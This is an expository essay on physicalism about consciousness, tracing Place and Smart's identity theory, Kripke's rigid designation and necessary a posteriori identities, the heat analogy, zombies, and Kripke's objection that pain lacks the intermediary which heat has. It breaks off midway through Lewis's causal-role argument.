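# Necessary identities known by observation as a defence of physicalism about consciousness

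## Rigid designation and necessary identities discovered by observation

Physicalism about consciousness is the view that experiences such as pains, tastes and visual impressions are physical, or at least that the physical facts necessitate them. Many physicalists hold that pain is identical to some physical state of the nervous system, just as water is identical to H2O. A long-standing objection to physicalism is that people can apparently conceive of a pain without a body, or of a perfectly functioning body without experience, and if mind and body could exist separately, they are not the same thing. Physicalists who accept the identity reply that people could once conceive just as easily of water without hydrogen, although such water was never possible. Some identities could not have been false even though people needed observation to discover them, and the identity of pain with a physical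 state may be one of these.

This answer draws on work in logic and the philosophy of language from the 1940s to the 1970s, especially that of the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who thought his account counted against physicalism about pain. The physicalists who first compared pain with lightning and clouds wrote before Kripke, and they believed that the identity was contingent, a truth that might have been false, which Kripke later denied.

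### The identity theory of Place and Smart

In the early 1950s, many physicalists about the mind were behaviourists, who treated talk of mental states as talk of what people do or tend to do. U. T. Place, who worked at Oxford's Institute of Experimental Psychology, accepted this account of knowing, wanting and intending, but thought that sensations, mental images and the way things look and sound required some sort of inner process. Place (1956), in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, proposed that this process goes on in the brain. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart had defended behaviourism in discussions with Place at the University of Adelaide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, Smart found that he could not refute Place and accepted his view.

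The main attraction of identifying sensations with brain processes was economy. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, observed that science was increasingly explaining organisms as physico-chemical mechanisms, with sensations as the one exception. To connect sensations to the brain, a dualist would need basic laws linking a sensation to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons, unlike any other basic law of nature. If sensations are brain processes, these extra laws are unnecessary.

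When Smart said that sensations are brain processes, he meant that they are strictly identical, not just correlated. Footprints can be correlated with a burglar, but Bill Sikes the burglar can't be correlated with himself. Neither Smart nor Place meant that "pain" has the same meaning as the name of some brain process. Aristotle could report his aches as well as anyone, even though he thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body. Place explained this by distinguishing the "is" of definition, as in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", from the "is" of composition, as in "his table is an old packing case". We can only learn that the table is a packing case by looking at it, not by thinking about the words.

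Place also saw that a correlation, however regular, does not amount to an identity. The tides vary regularly with the phases of the moon, but nobody concludes that a record of one is a record of the other. He argued that we say lightning *is* a motion of electric charges, and not merely that the two go together, because the physics explains the ordinary observation. Charges moving through the atmosphere produce the visual stimulation that leads people to report a flash. He expected neuroscience to explain what people report when they introspect in the same way.

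Place and Smart both called the identity contingent because it has to be discovered by observation. Place held that "consciousness is a process in the brain" is neither self-contradictory nor self-evident. He divided statements into those that are necessary because they are true by definition and those that are contingent because they must be checked by observation, so he classed this one as contingent. Smart did the same. He considered the objection that a person can imagine turning to stone and still having aches and pains, and replied that he could equally imagine lightning not being an electrical discharge, although it is one. In his view, such imagining shows only that the two expressions differ in meaning. This reply anticipates the later defence, but Polger points out in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* that Smart assumed an identity must be contingent if nobody can know it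 a priori, that is, without the help of observation. Most identity theorists since Kripke have rejected that assumption while still accepting the identity.

A *token* identity concerns single events, such as the claim that Jones's pain at six o'clock was the stimulation of Jones's C-fibres at six o'clock. A *type* identity concerns kinds, such as the claim that pain is C-fibre stimulation. The type identity implies the token identities, since it makes every case of pain a case of C-fibre stimulation. But one can accept the token identities alone, because each pain might be some physical event or other without a single physical kind covering them all. Kripke mentions Thomas Nagel and Donald Davidson as philosophers who take that line. The defence mostly concerns type identity, which is also the sort of identity involved in the comparison with water.

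### Possible worlds, and three distinctions

In *Naming and Necessity*, the edited transcript of three lectures he gave at Princeton in January 1970, Kripke (1980) uses *possible worlds* to discuss what could and could not have been the case. He explains the term with school arithmetic. When two dice, A and B, are thrown, there are thirty-six possible outcomes. Two of them add up to eleven, so the probability of an eleven is 1/18. The outcomes are ways the dice could land, and the calculation does not require thirty-five other pairs of dice to exist somewhere. We also do not need a way to tell which die is A in the outcome where A shows six and B shows five, because we specified the outcome as one in which *A* shows six. Possible worlds are the same sort of thing, except that each is a complete way that everything might have been. One of them is actual.

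The dice also show that we may describe possibilities by naming the things in them. If we could say only "one die shows six, the other five", we would count twenty-one outcomes instead of thirty-six. So someone who says that Richard Nixon might have lost the 1968 election is talking about Nixon himself and supposing that he lost, and doesn't need to search other worlds for a man who resembles him closely enough.

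With this in hand, three distinctions come apart that philosophers had largely treated as one.

A truth is *necessary* if it holds in every possible world, and *contingent* if it holds in the actual world but not in some other possible world. Whether a truth is necessary depends on how things could have been, not on what anyone knows.

A person knows something *a priori* if the knowledge does not rest on observation, and *a posteriori* if it does. Some truths can be known either way. If we believe that a large number is prime because a computer calculated it, our knowledge is a posteriori, since it rests on what we know about computers. Someone with enough patience could work out the same truth a priori.

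A statement is *analytic* if it is true because of what its words mean, like "bachelors are unmarried", and *synthetic* otherwise. Kripke stipulates that analytic truths are true in all possible worlds because of their meaning, which makes them both necessary and a priori. This does not imply that every truth that is both necessary and a priori is analytic.

Kripke thought that people had merged necessity with a priori knowability without an argument, though he did not think their reasons were silly. One reason was that if a statement is true in every possible world, one should be able to check it by running through the worlds in one's head. The other was that if one can know something without looking at the actual world, its truth should not depend on which world is actual. His first illustration was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In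 1970 nobody had a proof or a counterexample. On the ordinary view of mathematics, the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, since the sums do not come out differently in different worlds. It does not follow that anyone knew which, or even that there was a proof to find.

### Rigid designators

Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, but someone else might have invented them first. When we talk about a world in which that happened, the description "the inventor of bifocals" picks out that other person. Its meaning has not changed, as a University of Washington handout on Kripke points out. The name "Benjamin Franklin" still picks out Franklin, and we say that he did not invent bifocals in that world.

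Kripke calls an expression a *rigid designator* if it designates the same thing in every possible world in which that thing exists. He argues that names are rigid and most descriptions are not. His test is whether something else could have been the thing designated. "The US President in 1970" is not rigid, because Hubert Humphrey could have been the President then, but "Nixon" is rigid, because no one other than Nixon could have been Nixon. He might have had a different name, but we use our name for him to describe that situation, whatever people in it would have called him. A few descriptions are also rigid because of what they describe. "The smallest prime", for example, designates the number two in every world.

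Pain and water are not individuals, so the definition must also cover general terms. In *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, Soames extends it by letting a general term designate a property or kind. The term is rigid if it designates the same property or kind in every world in which that property or kind exists. "The colour of a cloudless sky at noon" is not rigid, because under a different atmosphere it would have designated some other colour, whereas "blue" would still have designated blue. Even with a rigid term, the instances of the property or kind can vary from world to world. Another world may contain more water than ours, in different places, but "water" designates the same kind in both.

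Soames notes that "square", "bachelor" and "automobile" are also rigid in this sense, and that it is hard to find a single-word general term that is not. On his reading of Kripke, "water" and "gold" differ from these terms because they do not abbreviate any description that speakers associate with them. Soames also remarks that the rigidity of "pain", which Kripke takes for granted, is not entirely obvious.

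### Why identical things are necessarily identical

The central result is a short piece of logic. Ruth Barcan Marcus first derived it, in 1947, within a formal system of modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility). W. V. O. Quine gave a simpler version in 1953, and Kripke's *Identity and Necessity* (1971) made it familiar to philosophers at large. Write □ for "necessarily". Then:

1. ∀x □(x = x). Everything is necessarily identical to itself.
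2. ∀x∀y [x = y → (Fx → Fy)]. If x and y are the same thing, then any property F that x has, y has.
3. ∀x∀y [x = y → (□(x = x) → □(x = y))]. This is line 2 with a particular property in place of F, that of being necessarily identical to x.
4. ∀x∀y [x = y → □(x = y)]. Line 1 guarantees that □(x = x), so we can drop that condition from line 3.

So if x and y are the same thing, they could not have been two things. (Strictly, one should allow for worlds in which the thing does not exist, but Kripke sets this aside and the argument does not depend on it.) Kripke also gives a shorter argument for this without symbols, by asking what a counterexample would be. Any pair consists of either two distinct things or a thing and itself. Two distinct things are not identical to begin with, and nothing could have failed to be itself, so neither kind of pair can be a counterexample.

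Anyone who wants to resist the argument has to do so at the third line, by denying that "being necessarily identical to x" stands for a genuine property. Quine's example suggests a reason to deny it. Nine is necessarily odd, and nine was the number of the planets by the count of the time, but the number of the planets might have been even. Whether that number is necessarily odd therefore seems to depend on how we describe it, which would mean that necessity belongs to descriptions and not to things. Kripke thought that this had common sense backwards. Suppose someone points at Nixon and says that he might have lost, and a bystander objects that this is true of him as "Nixon" but not as "the winner". Kripke thought the bystander was the one with a philosophical theory, since ordinary people understand perfectly well that the winner, that man there, might have lost. Kripke acknowledged that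 this is an appeal to intuition, but he doubted that there was any better evidence about anything.

### From things to sentences

The proof is about things, whatever we call them, and contains no names. To determine which *sentences* of the form "a is b" are necessary, we also need the notion of rigidity.

If a true identity sentence has a rigid designator on each side, both designate the same object in the actual world and in every other world where that object exists. There is therefore no world in which they designate different things, so the sentence is necessary. This reasoning fails if either designator is non-rigid. Franklin invented bifocals and was the first Postmaster General of the United States, so "the inventor of bifocals was the first Postmaster General" is true, but it might not have been. This is no exception to the proof. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) explains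 that, on Kripke's view, it is contingent that one person attained both distinctions, but not that the person was himself.

Kripke distinguishes three theses: that identical objects are necessarily identical, that true identity sentences between rigid designators are necessary, and that identity sentences between the ordinary names of a natural language are necessary. He regards the first two as self-evident matters of logic. The third depends on the claim that English names are rigid, which someone could reject while accepting the first two.

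This is a problem for the identity theory as Place and Smart left it, because they held that sensations are strictly but contingently identical to brain processes. Kripke objected that talk of "contingently identical" objects let philosophers treat a designator as both rigid and non-rigid. If "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid, then either pain is necessarily C-fibre stimulation or it is not C-fibre stimulation, and the identity theorist can no longer say, as Smart did, that they are identical but might not have been.

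### Hesperus and Phosphorus

"Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. Both are the planet Venus. If names are rigid, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is a necessary truth, which raises the question of how astronomers could have discovered it by observation.

Marcus and Quine had argued about this in the early 1960s. Marcus held that true identities between genuine names are necessary and, as Kripke remembered the discussion, that you should therefore be able to find out from a good dictionary whether two names have the same bearer. Quine replied that we might tag Venus one evening and again one morning before sunrise, and that we would need observation to discover that we had tagged the same planet twice. Kripke thought Marcus was right that such identities are necessary and Quine was right that discovering them can take observation. These claims conflict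 only if every necessary truth is a priori.

The mechanism that lets both be right is *reference-fixing*. Imagine the person who first used the name "Hesperus", and suppose that he introduced it for the body in a certain position in the evening sky. The description tells everyone which body he means. It does not become the meaning of the name. If a comet had struck Hesperus long ago and knocked it off course, Hesperus would not have been in that position, and it would still have been Hesperus. (Later speakers mostly need no such description. They pick up the name from other speakers, and Kripke thinks that a chain of use leading back to the first naming settles whom or what they refer to.)

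Kripke's clearest example of the difference is someone who stipulates that one metre is to be the length of a certain stick S at a time t₀. She then knows, without measuring anything, that S is one metre long at t₀. But S might have been longer at that time if somebody had heated it. "One metre" rigidly designates a certain length, and she used the stick only to pick out that length. It is therefore a priori but contingent that S is one metre long at t₀, the reverse of the identity of Hesperus and Phosphorus, which is necessary but known by observation. Kripke concedes in a note that she has perhaps not learned any new fact about the world by her stipulation, and that someone might find a way to restate the thesis that everything a priori is necessary so as to escape the example, though he did not know how. He thought the converse thesis, that everything necessary is a priori, was false in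 any case.

Before the discovery that Hesperus is Phosphorus, people knew that they saw a bright body in one place in the evening and a bright body in another place in the morning. There are possible worlds in which someone has exactly that evidence and introduces the same two names in the same way, but is looking at two different planets. The early astronomers could not tell from their evidence that they were not in such a world, so they had to investigate. But such a world is not one in which Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets. We use both names only for Venus, and at least one of the two planets in that world is not Venus, whatever the inhabitants call it.

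"The body seen there in the evening is the body seen there in the morning" is contingent because both descriptions are non-rigid, whereas "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessary. We used those descriptions to fix the reference of the names, so someone who notices that the first sentence might have been false can easily make the mistake of thinking the second might have been false too.

### Water and H2O

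Kripke extends this treatment to substances. Soames gives an idealised account of how "water" might have entered the language. Speakers stipulate that it is to designate whatever property explains the most salient features of nearly all the samples they have encountered, such as being clear and drinkable, and boiling and freezing at certain temperatures. "Nearly all" allows for a few samples that lack the property. No one actually made this stipulation, but speakers use the word much as though someone had. They can use it competently for centuries without knowing what the property is.

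On this account, a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up would not be water. Kripke calls it "fool's water", comparing it to iron pyrites, which looks like gold but isn't. He says the same about other possible worlds. If the lakes had contained fool's water, they would have contained something other than water, not water with a different composition. Kripke also considers "polywater", a supposed form of water with quite different observable properties, which was reported from the Soviet Union around the time of his lectures. He held that if it was the same substance as ordinary water, it was water, however different it looked.

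By reflecting on how the words work, we can know a priori that *if* water is H2O, then it is necessarily H2O. We need chemistry to know that water is H2O, and from these two premises it follows that water is necessarily H2O. This conclusion is a posteriori because one of the premises is. According to Soames, we need observation to rule out scenarios that we can conceive of and cannot exclude by reasoning, such as water's turning out to be an element. Such a scenario need not be a way the world could have been.

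Soames warns that evidence of a correlation is not enough to establish a necessary identity. "Water is H2O" may mean that the kind water is the kind H2O, or only that every quantity of water is a quantity of H2O and vice versa. The first claim, if true, is necessary, and makes the second necessary too. But someone who has established only the second cannot conclude that it is necessary, since two different kinds might always occur together in the actual world but not in another possible world. The same holds for pain. Finding that people are in pain when and only when their brains are in a certain state would establish only a correlation, which, as Kripke remarks, a dualist can accept as readily as an identity theorist can. The argument for necessity can start only once there is reason to believe the identity.

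### Conceivability, P, Q and zombies

Later writers state the dispute using a few terms of their own. Something is *conceivable*, roughly, if reasoning alone does not rule it out. Before chemistry, it was conceivable that water was an element. A largest prime number is not conceivable, because a proof rules it out, though someone who has not seen the proof may think otherwise.

*P* stands for the complete physical truth about the world, and *Q* for some truth about conscious experience, such as that somebody is in pain. Physicalists hold that *P* necessitates *Q*, meaning that no possible world has *P* true and *Q* false. Those who compare the identity of mind and body to that of water and H₂O add that *Q* does not follow from *P* by reasoning alone, so "*P* and not *Q*" is conceivable but impossible.

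A *zombie* is an imagined being that is physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. Its nerves are in the same states, and it winces and complains just as its conscious twin does. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false. Some physicalists do not accept that the idea is even coherent. Robert Kirk, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argued that anything with all of those neural and behavioural properties would be conscious. Physicalists who follow the water model accept that we can conceive of zombies but deny that zombies are possible.

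Finally, philosophers use "C-fibre stimulation" as a placeholder for whatever physical state pain turns out to be. C-fibres are real nerve fibres, but whether the phrase fits the neuroscience of pain is a separate question. Kripke told his audience that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres except that people said their stimulation was correlated with pain, and that anyone who disliked the example should substitute another rigid designator.

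## The defence modelled on heat, and Kripke's objection to it

Since Kripke, physicalists who identify pain with a physical state have had to say that pain without a body is impossible, however easily people imagine it. To make this believable, they point to scientific discoveries where something easy to imagine turned out to be impossible. Kripke's own discussion is mostly about heat, which he takes to be the motion of molecules. (Physicists would state the identity more carefully, but the argument does not depend on the details.)

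### The defence step by step

1. We can conceive of pain without C-fibre stimulation, and of C-fibre stimulation without pain.
2. We can also conceive of heat without molecular motion, and of molecular motion without heat.
3. Yet heat is molecular motion, and necessarily so. Neither could exist without the other.
4. So conceiving of two things apart does not show that they could exist apart, or that they are two things at all.
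5. So the first premise does not show that pain is distinct from C-fibre stimulation.

The second premise is easy to accept. In the eighteenth century many chemists believed that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. They were wrong, but they did not contradict themselves, and thinking harder about the word "heat" would not have corrected them. The third premise holds for the same reason as it does for water and H2O. If a fluid had flowed out of fires and warmed people's hands, it would not have been heat.

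The defence answers an argument that goes back to Descartes, who held that his mind could exist without his body and concluded that they were distinct. Kripke remarks that Descartes could equally well have started from the claim that the body could exist without the mind. Both versions infer what is possible from what is conceivable, and then what is actual from what is possible. Place and Smart in effect rejected the second inference by calling the identity contingent. Kripke considers only one reply plainly inadmissible, the one that "cheerfully accepts the Cartesian premise while denying the Cartesian conclusion". Saying that the word "pain" happens not to be rigid does not help much either. Speaks (2018) points out in *Kripke's argument against materialism* that a dualist could restate the argument using any other term that rigidly designates the same thing.

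The defence therefore rejects the first move. It accepts Descartes' claim that mind and body are distinct if they could exist apart, but denies that being able to conceive of them existing apart shows that they could.

None of this gives a reason to think that pain *is* C-fibre stimulation. Someone who thought that pain was the beating of the heart could use the same five steps to conclude that our ability to conceive of the two apart does not refute the identity. Evidence separates a good identification from a bad one, and in the case of heat it came from physics.

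The fourth step is also weaker than it may look, because it shows only that conceivability can mislead, not that it misleads us about pain. Some straight sticks look bent in water, but that gives you little reason to think a bent-looking stick is straight unless you know it is in water. Kripke similarly objects that the defence must show that what makes conceivability misleading in other cases is also present in the case of pain.

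### A priori and a posteriori physicalism

The defence helps only physicalists who accept its first premise, and some do not. Physicalists all agree that the physical truth *P* necessitates the truth about experience *Q*. *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze* (Howell 2015) describes how they disagree about whether one could deduce *Q* from *P* by reasoning alone. *A priori physicalists* hold that one could, in which case zombies are inconceivable, even if nobody has worked through the reasoning. *A posteriori physicalists* hold that one could not, so that zombies are conceivable, though impossible. David Chalmers, who rejects both views, calls them type-A and type-B materialism.

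A posteriori physicalists think that even an ideal reasoner who knew all of *P* could not deduce *Q*, not just that the deduction is too hard for us. Howell compares the question of whether *Q* can be deduced from *P* to the question of whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic. If someone proved that the derivation would be too long for any living creature to follow, mathematicians might stop looking for it, but they would not conclude that the conjecture does not follow.

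A priori and a posteriori physicalists agree that we need to study the brain, since nobody can discover *P* from an armchair. Smart, for example, thought it took observation to learn that sensations are brain processes. But *Physicalism and the A Priori*, by Jackson, who learned the identity theory from Smart and David Armstrong in the 1960s, counts them both as a priori physicalists. They analysed mental terms without using any distinctively mental vocabulary. On one such analysis, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and typically causes wincing and groaning. Someone who knew the whole physical truth would know which state that was and who was in it, and could therefore deduce who was in pain. A posteriori physicalists think this deduction would leave out how the pain feels.

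Howell also uses the story of Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact while living in a black and white room. A priori physicalists say that Mary could work out what it is like to see red before she sees it. A posteriori physicalists say that she could not, even though the physical facts she knows necessitate what it is like. On their view, when she sees something red, she comes to know a fact she already knew in a new way.

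Howell finds a posteriori physicalism surprising. If you know the area of every American state, you can work out that Alaska is the largest, and it would be odd to say that the areas determine which state is largest but that nobody could infer this from them. Kripke's examples make the position look less odd, and a posteriori physicalists suggest that *P* may necessitate *Q* in the way that truths about H2O necessitate truths about water. Chalmers writes in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality* that almost every type-B materialist of the preceding years had appealed to Kripke's examples, with Brian Loar a notable exception.

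Kripke's examples differ from the physicalist's case in how much the premise covers. A statement about water describes a small part of the world. Someone can understand it fully without knowing what connects the word "water" with H2O, because that is a further fact about speakers and their surroundings. But if physicalism is true, *P* covers everything, including speakers, their words and whatever connects the words to things. An ideal reasoner who knew *P* would know these further facts, and Howell finds it hard to see what could still prevent the deduction. He does not think this settles the matter. The objection assumes that the link between the physical and experience works like the familiar cases, but nearly everyone agrees that experience is special in some way, so perhaps we should expect a difference.

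Jackson objects that a posteriori physicalism cannot be a view about properties. Every property necessitates itself a priori, so if pain is a physical property, at least one physical property, pain itself, necessitates pain a priori. The need for observation must then come from the sentences or concepts we use for pain. Jackson doubts that a thesis about sentences or concepts can answer someone worried about zombies. That person is thinking about a property they notice in themselves when something looks red, and it seems to them quite different from anything in physics.

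A posteriori physicalists can accept the first part of this. The caloric chemists had two ways of thinking about a single property and did not know it was one property, so they did not think that a property was distinct from itself. The second part is harder to answer. Once chemists knew enough physics, they could see how molecular motion does everything they had known heat to do. A posteriori physicalists need to explain why the two ways of thinking about pain would remain unconnected even for someone who knew all of physics.

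### What philosophers and others believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 academic philosophers responded, 23 per cent of those invited. Among those who answered the question about the mind, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1 per cent towards non-physicalism. On the question about zombies, 36.5 per cent thought zombies conceivable but not possible, 24.4 per cent thought them possible, and 16.4 per cent thought them inconceivable. The rest gave other answers, such as that the question was unclear or that they were undecided.

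An a posteriori physicalist should answer "conceivable but not possible", and an a priori physicalist "inconceivable". More than twice as many respondents chose the first answer as the second. Some dualists also think zombies impossible, because they believe that physical states necessarily bring non-physical experiences with them, so the answers are an imperfect measure of physicalism. The figures had changed little since 2009. In a comparison limited to similar departments, and counting skipped questions as "other", the share who thought zombies conceivable but impossible rose from 35.6 to 36.9 per cent, and the share who thought them possible fell from 23.3 to 19.9 per cent.

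Of a smaller group who answered a more specific question about consciousness, 13.3 per cent favoured the identity theory and 33.0 per cent favoured functionalism, the view that a mental state consists in the role it plays in a larger system. The defence matters to functionalists too, because they may hold that pain is a functional state and that we need observation to discover this. They would then face the same objection from zombies and could give the same reply.

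*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) compares laypeople's views of consciousness and digestion. Participants answered the same questions about each, such as whether physical parts make it up and whether those parts are enough to produce it. They generally took digestion to be physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

### Kripke's objection

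Kripke considers the defence in the last pages of *Naming and Necessity*. He agrees that it has the right form, since it attacks Descartes's premise instead of accepting the premise and resisting the conclusion. He does not think that it succeeds. His objection has five parts:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid designators.
2. So if pain is C-fibre stimulation, it is necessarily C-fibre stimulation.
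3. But it seems that either of them could have existed without the other.
4. So anyone who identifies them must hold that this is an illusion, and must explain the illusion away.
5. The explanation that works for heat does not work for pain.

Kripke supports the first premise by considering what is essential to pain. Benjamin Franklin could have existed without inventing anything. Kripke asks his audience to think of a particular pain they once had, and whether that very sensation could have existed without being a sensation. He finds the idea absurd. A physicalist might say that some brain state is a pain only because of what typically causes it and what it typically makes people do, in which case the same state could have occurred without being a pain. Kripke replies that this would mean that the pain he has now could have existed without being a mental state at all. (David Lewis, who held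 a view of this type, denied that "pain" is rigid, as Pelman, in *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'*, recounts.)

The second premise commits the physicalist to more than it may seem to. If a particular pain, A, is identical to a particular brain state, B, then whatever is essential to one is essential to the other. Kripke thinks that B consists in a certain arrangement of brain cells and could not have existed without it, so A could not have either. And since A is essentially a pain, so is B. For types of state, the identity implies that there could never be a C-fibre stimulation that was not a pain, or a pain that was not a C-fibre stimulation. Kripke calls these consequences "surprising and counterintuitive", but he does not treat them as a refutation, because it is also surprising that heat is necessarily molecular motion.

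Philosophers often take the third premise to rest on a rule that whatever we can imagine is possible. Byrne (2007) argues in *Possibility and Imagination* that this misreads Kripke, who never states such a rule or says what imagining is. Kripke did write, in the earlier lecture "Identity and Necessity", that materialists must think we are under an illusion when we suppose we can imagine that there could have been pains without brain states. But if he had been relying on a rule about imagination, Byrne argues, he would have overlooked the most obvious reply, that we can imagine the situation although it is impossible. On Byrne's reading, Kripke simply reports that C-fibre stimulation could apparently have occurred without pain, and expects most people to agree.

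If Byrne is right, the five-step defence does not quite meet Kripke's objection. The defence undermines an inference from what is conceivable to what is possible, and Kripke may not be making one. He starts from the conviction that the conscious state and the physical state could occur separately, much as people are convinced that Nixon might have lost an election. As the fourth premise requires, a physicalist has to explain why people have this conviction even though it is false, and not just show that conceivability is an unreliable guide to possibility.

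### How the explanation works for heat

Kripke had already explained several appearances of this kind. He thinks people who say that heat might have turned out not to be molecular motion are wrong, and have confused their claim with a similar one that is true.

Speakers originally picked out heat by the sensation it causes, which Kripke calls "S". The word "heat" came to designate whatever produces S in us, and that turned out to be molecular motion. But molecular motion need not have produced S. With different nerves, people might have felt nothing when molecules moved quickly, and might have felt S when something else was present, perhaps a certain kind of light. On a planet where light produces S, people might call the light "heat". Judging only by their sensations, they would be in the same position as we were before we discovered that heat is molecular motion. But they would be using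 the word for something other than heat.

Heat thus seems able to exist without molecular motion because something else really could have produced S. Molecular motion seems able to exist without heat because it really could have existed without producing S in anyone. In each case people have imagined something possible but described it wrongly, because they used "heat" for whatever feels hot.

This makes heat a less helpful example for the physicalist. It does refute the rule that whatever we can conceive is possible *as we describe it*. But a dualist can adopt the more careful rule that whenever we coherently conceive of something, some real possibility corresponds to it, though we may have misdescribed that possibility. The examples of heat, water and Hesperus all fit this rule, and Chalmers later built an argument against physicalism on a rule of this sort. To refute the more careful rule,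 physicalists would need a case in which we coherently conceive of something and no real possibility corresponds to it.

### Why Kripke thinks it fails for pain

Suppose we try to explain away the apparent possibility of C-fibre stimulation without pain in the same way. With heat, molecular motion really could occur without anyone feeling it as heat. The corresponding possibility is that C-fibre stimulation could occur without a creature feeling it as pain. But if the creature does not feel it as pain, there is no pain. The explanation would therefore concede that C-fibre stimulation without pain really is possible, which the physicalist denies.

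The defence also fails to explain away the apparent possibility of pain without C-fibre stimulation. That would require a situation in which something other than C-fibre stimulation makes a person feel just as they do when they are in pain, although they are not in pain. There is no such situation, because a person who feels that way is in pain, whatever is happening in their nerves.

Kripke traces the difference to the sensation of heat, which comes between molecular motion and the person who detects it. Because heat and the sensation of heat are two things, either can occur without the other. A feverish person may feel hot in a cold room, and a rock in an empty desert may be hot with nobody there to feel it. No such intermediary comes between a pain and the person who has it. Physicalists cannot supply one by saying that C-fibre stimulation produces a feeling of pain, because they think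 that the stimulation *is* the feeling.

Kripke puts the same point in terms of evidence. Someone who feels the sensation of heat when there is no heat can have all the sensory evidence they would have if heat were present. But someone who has the same evidence they would have if they were in pain is in pain, and someone who has the same evidence they would have without pain is not. He also puts the point in terms of reference. "Heat" and "pain" are both rigid, but speakers fix the reference of "heat" by a property that heat might have lacked, that of causing the sensation of heat. They fix the reference of "pain" by how pain feels, and Kripke holds that nothing could lack this feeling and still be pain.

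Howell describes this as a difference between opaque and transparent concepts. Our ordinary concept of water is opaque, because it picks out water by features such as being wet and drinkable, which leave open what water is. The concept of pain is transparent, because it picks out pain by its painfulness, which is what makes something a pain. Howell further objects that if a complete physical description of a state leaves open whether the state is painful, then either the description has left out what is essential to the state or the state is not pain. The physicalist cannot accept either. This objection assumes more than Kripke's comparison with heat does, because it requires that having the concept of pain reveals what pain essentially is. Someone could agree with Kripke that whatever feels like pain is pain, and still think that the feeling has a physical nature that we do not learn about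 by having it.

Kripke's objection requires that pain and the feeling of pain never occur without each other. A physicalist can consistently agree, and add that neither ever occurs without C-fibre stimulation, since on the physicalist's view all three are the same thing. But the physicalist must still explain why it seems so clear that pain and C-fibre stimulation could occur separately, and can no longer use the explanation given for heat.

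### What God would have to do

Kripke also gives a version of the argument mostly without technical terms. He asks what God, in creating the world, has to do to make heat molecular motion. It seems that He only has to create the molecular motion. If the molecules of the air are moving fast enough, the air is hot, even if there are no creatures to notice. Kripke mentions that God created light before any animals that could see it, and supposes the same goes for heat.

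It may still seem to us that, having set the molecules moving, God would have had a further choice about whether to turn their motion into heat. Kripke thinks this is an illusion, which arises because God did have a further task. God had to make creatures who would *feel* molecular motion as heat, with nerves that produced S in the right circumstances. Only then could anyone discover that heat is the motion of molecules.

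Now suppose that God wants to create C-fibre stimulation. He has to make creatures with C-fibres and arrange for something to stimulate them. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, He then has nothing left to do to create pain. But it seems that He would still have to make the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, since He could apparently have made them feel it as a tickle, as warmth, or not at all. If He really had that choice, C-fibre stimulation could have existed without pain, and since both terms are rigid, the two are not identical.

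We can explain God's extra work in the case of heat as providing observers, but in the case of pain the extra work seems to be creating the pain itself.

The story makes the intuition vivid but adds no evidence for it. A physicalist will say that God had no such choice, and only seems to have had one because we are imagining the C-fibres and the pain separately. Kripke says only that the other outcomes would "apparently" have been within God's powers, and he draws his conclusion on the condition that they really were.

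### The two directions

Kripke mostly discusses the brain state without the pain, but says that the pain without the brain state also raises problems that the comparison with heat cannot solve. Byrne notes that Kripke had mentioned both cases in "Identity and Necessity", where the second was a creature in pain that might not have a brain at all. This second case is the closest to Descartes, who wanted to show that he could exist without his body.

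Either case, if it were possible, would refute the claim that pain is C-fibre stimulation, but the two cases are not equally serious objections to physicalism in general. Suppose that an octopus or an alien could be in pain without having any C-fibres. Then pain is not C-fibre stimulation, but the creature's pain might still be physical, because some other physical state might be responsible for it. Refuting physicalism this way would require a pain with no physical basis, and it would not be enough for such a pain to be merely possible in some other world. Many physicalists claim only that everything in *our* world is physical, and they can accept that ghosts might have existed.

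The other direction is a greater threat to physicalism, because the mere possibility of zombies would refute every form of it. Physicalists cannot avoid this by replacing C-fibre stimulation with a more complicated brain state, or with the physical state of the whole universe. Later writers have therefore argued mostly about zombies and much less about disembodied minds. Kripke ends by saying that materialists must hold that a physical description of the world is complete and that any mental facts follow from it necessarily. He does not think any identity theorist has argued convincingly against the intuition that mental facts do not follow in this way.

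### What Kripke leaves open

Kripke does not claim to have refuted physicalism, only that his considerations "tell heavily against the usual forms of materialism". He writes that the failure of the usual moves is "no proof that no moves are available", and that he cannot discuss all the possibilities. His argument rules out explaining the apparent contingency of the link between pain and the brain in the way that works for heat, but physicalists can look for another explanation. In a 1974 footnote, Thomas Nagel suggested that the link appears contingent because we imagine experiences and brain states in different ways. Others have questioned the first part of the objection, asking whether "pain" picks out its referent in the way Kripke says.

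## Whether "heat" and "pain" refer as Kripke says

Kripke's objection depends on how "pain" and "heat" refer. He holds that "pain" is rigid, that anything that is a pain is essentially one, that pain never occurs without the feeling of pain or the feeling without pain, and that people pick out heat by a sensation it happens to cause. Physicalists have denied each of these claims. Some of these denials don't help a physicalist who wants the identity to be necessary, because they lead back to the contingent identity that Place and Smart defended.

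### Pain as the occupant of a causal role

In the 1960s David Armstrong and David Lewis independently arrived at the view that "pain" works like a description. Armstrong's formula, which Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, quotes, is that a mental state is primarily a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, traces the description to a theory that everyone shares and nobody has written out, about how mental states arise from what happens to people, affect one another and lead to behaviour. Injury typically causes pain, for example, and pain makes it hard to attend to anything else. "Pain" means the state that typically occupies this role. Lewis then argues:

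1. Pain is the state that occupies the pain role (by analysis of the word).
2. C-fibre stimulation is the state that occupies the pain role (by science).
3. So pain is C-fibre stimulation.

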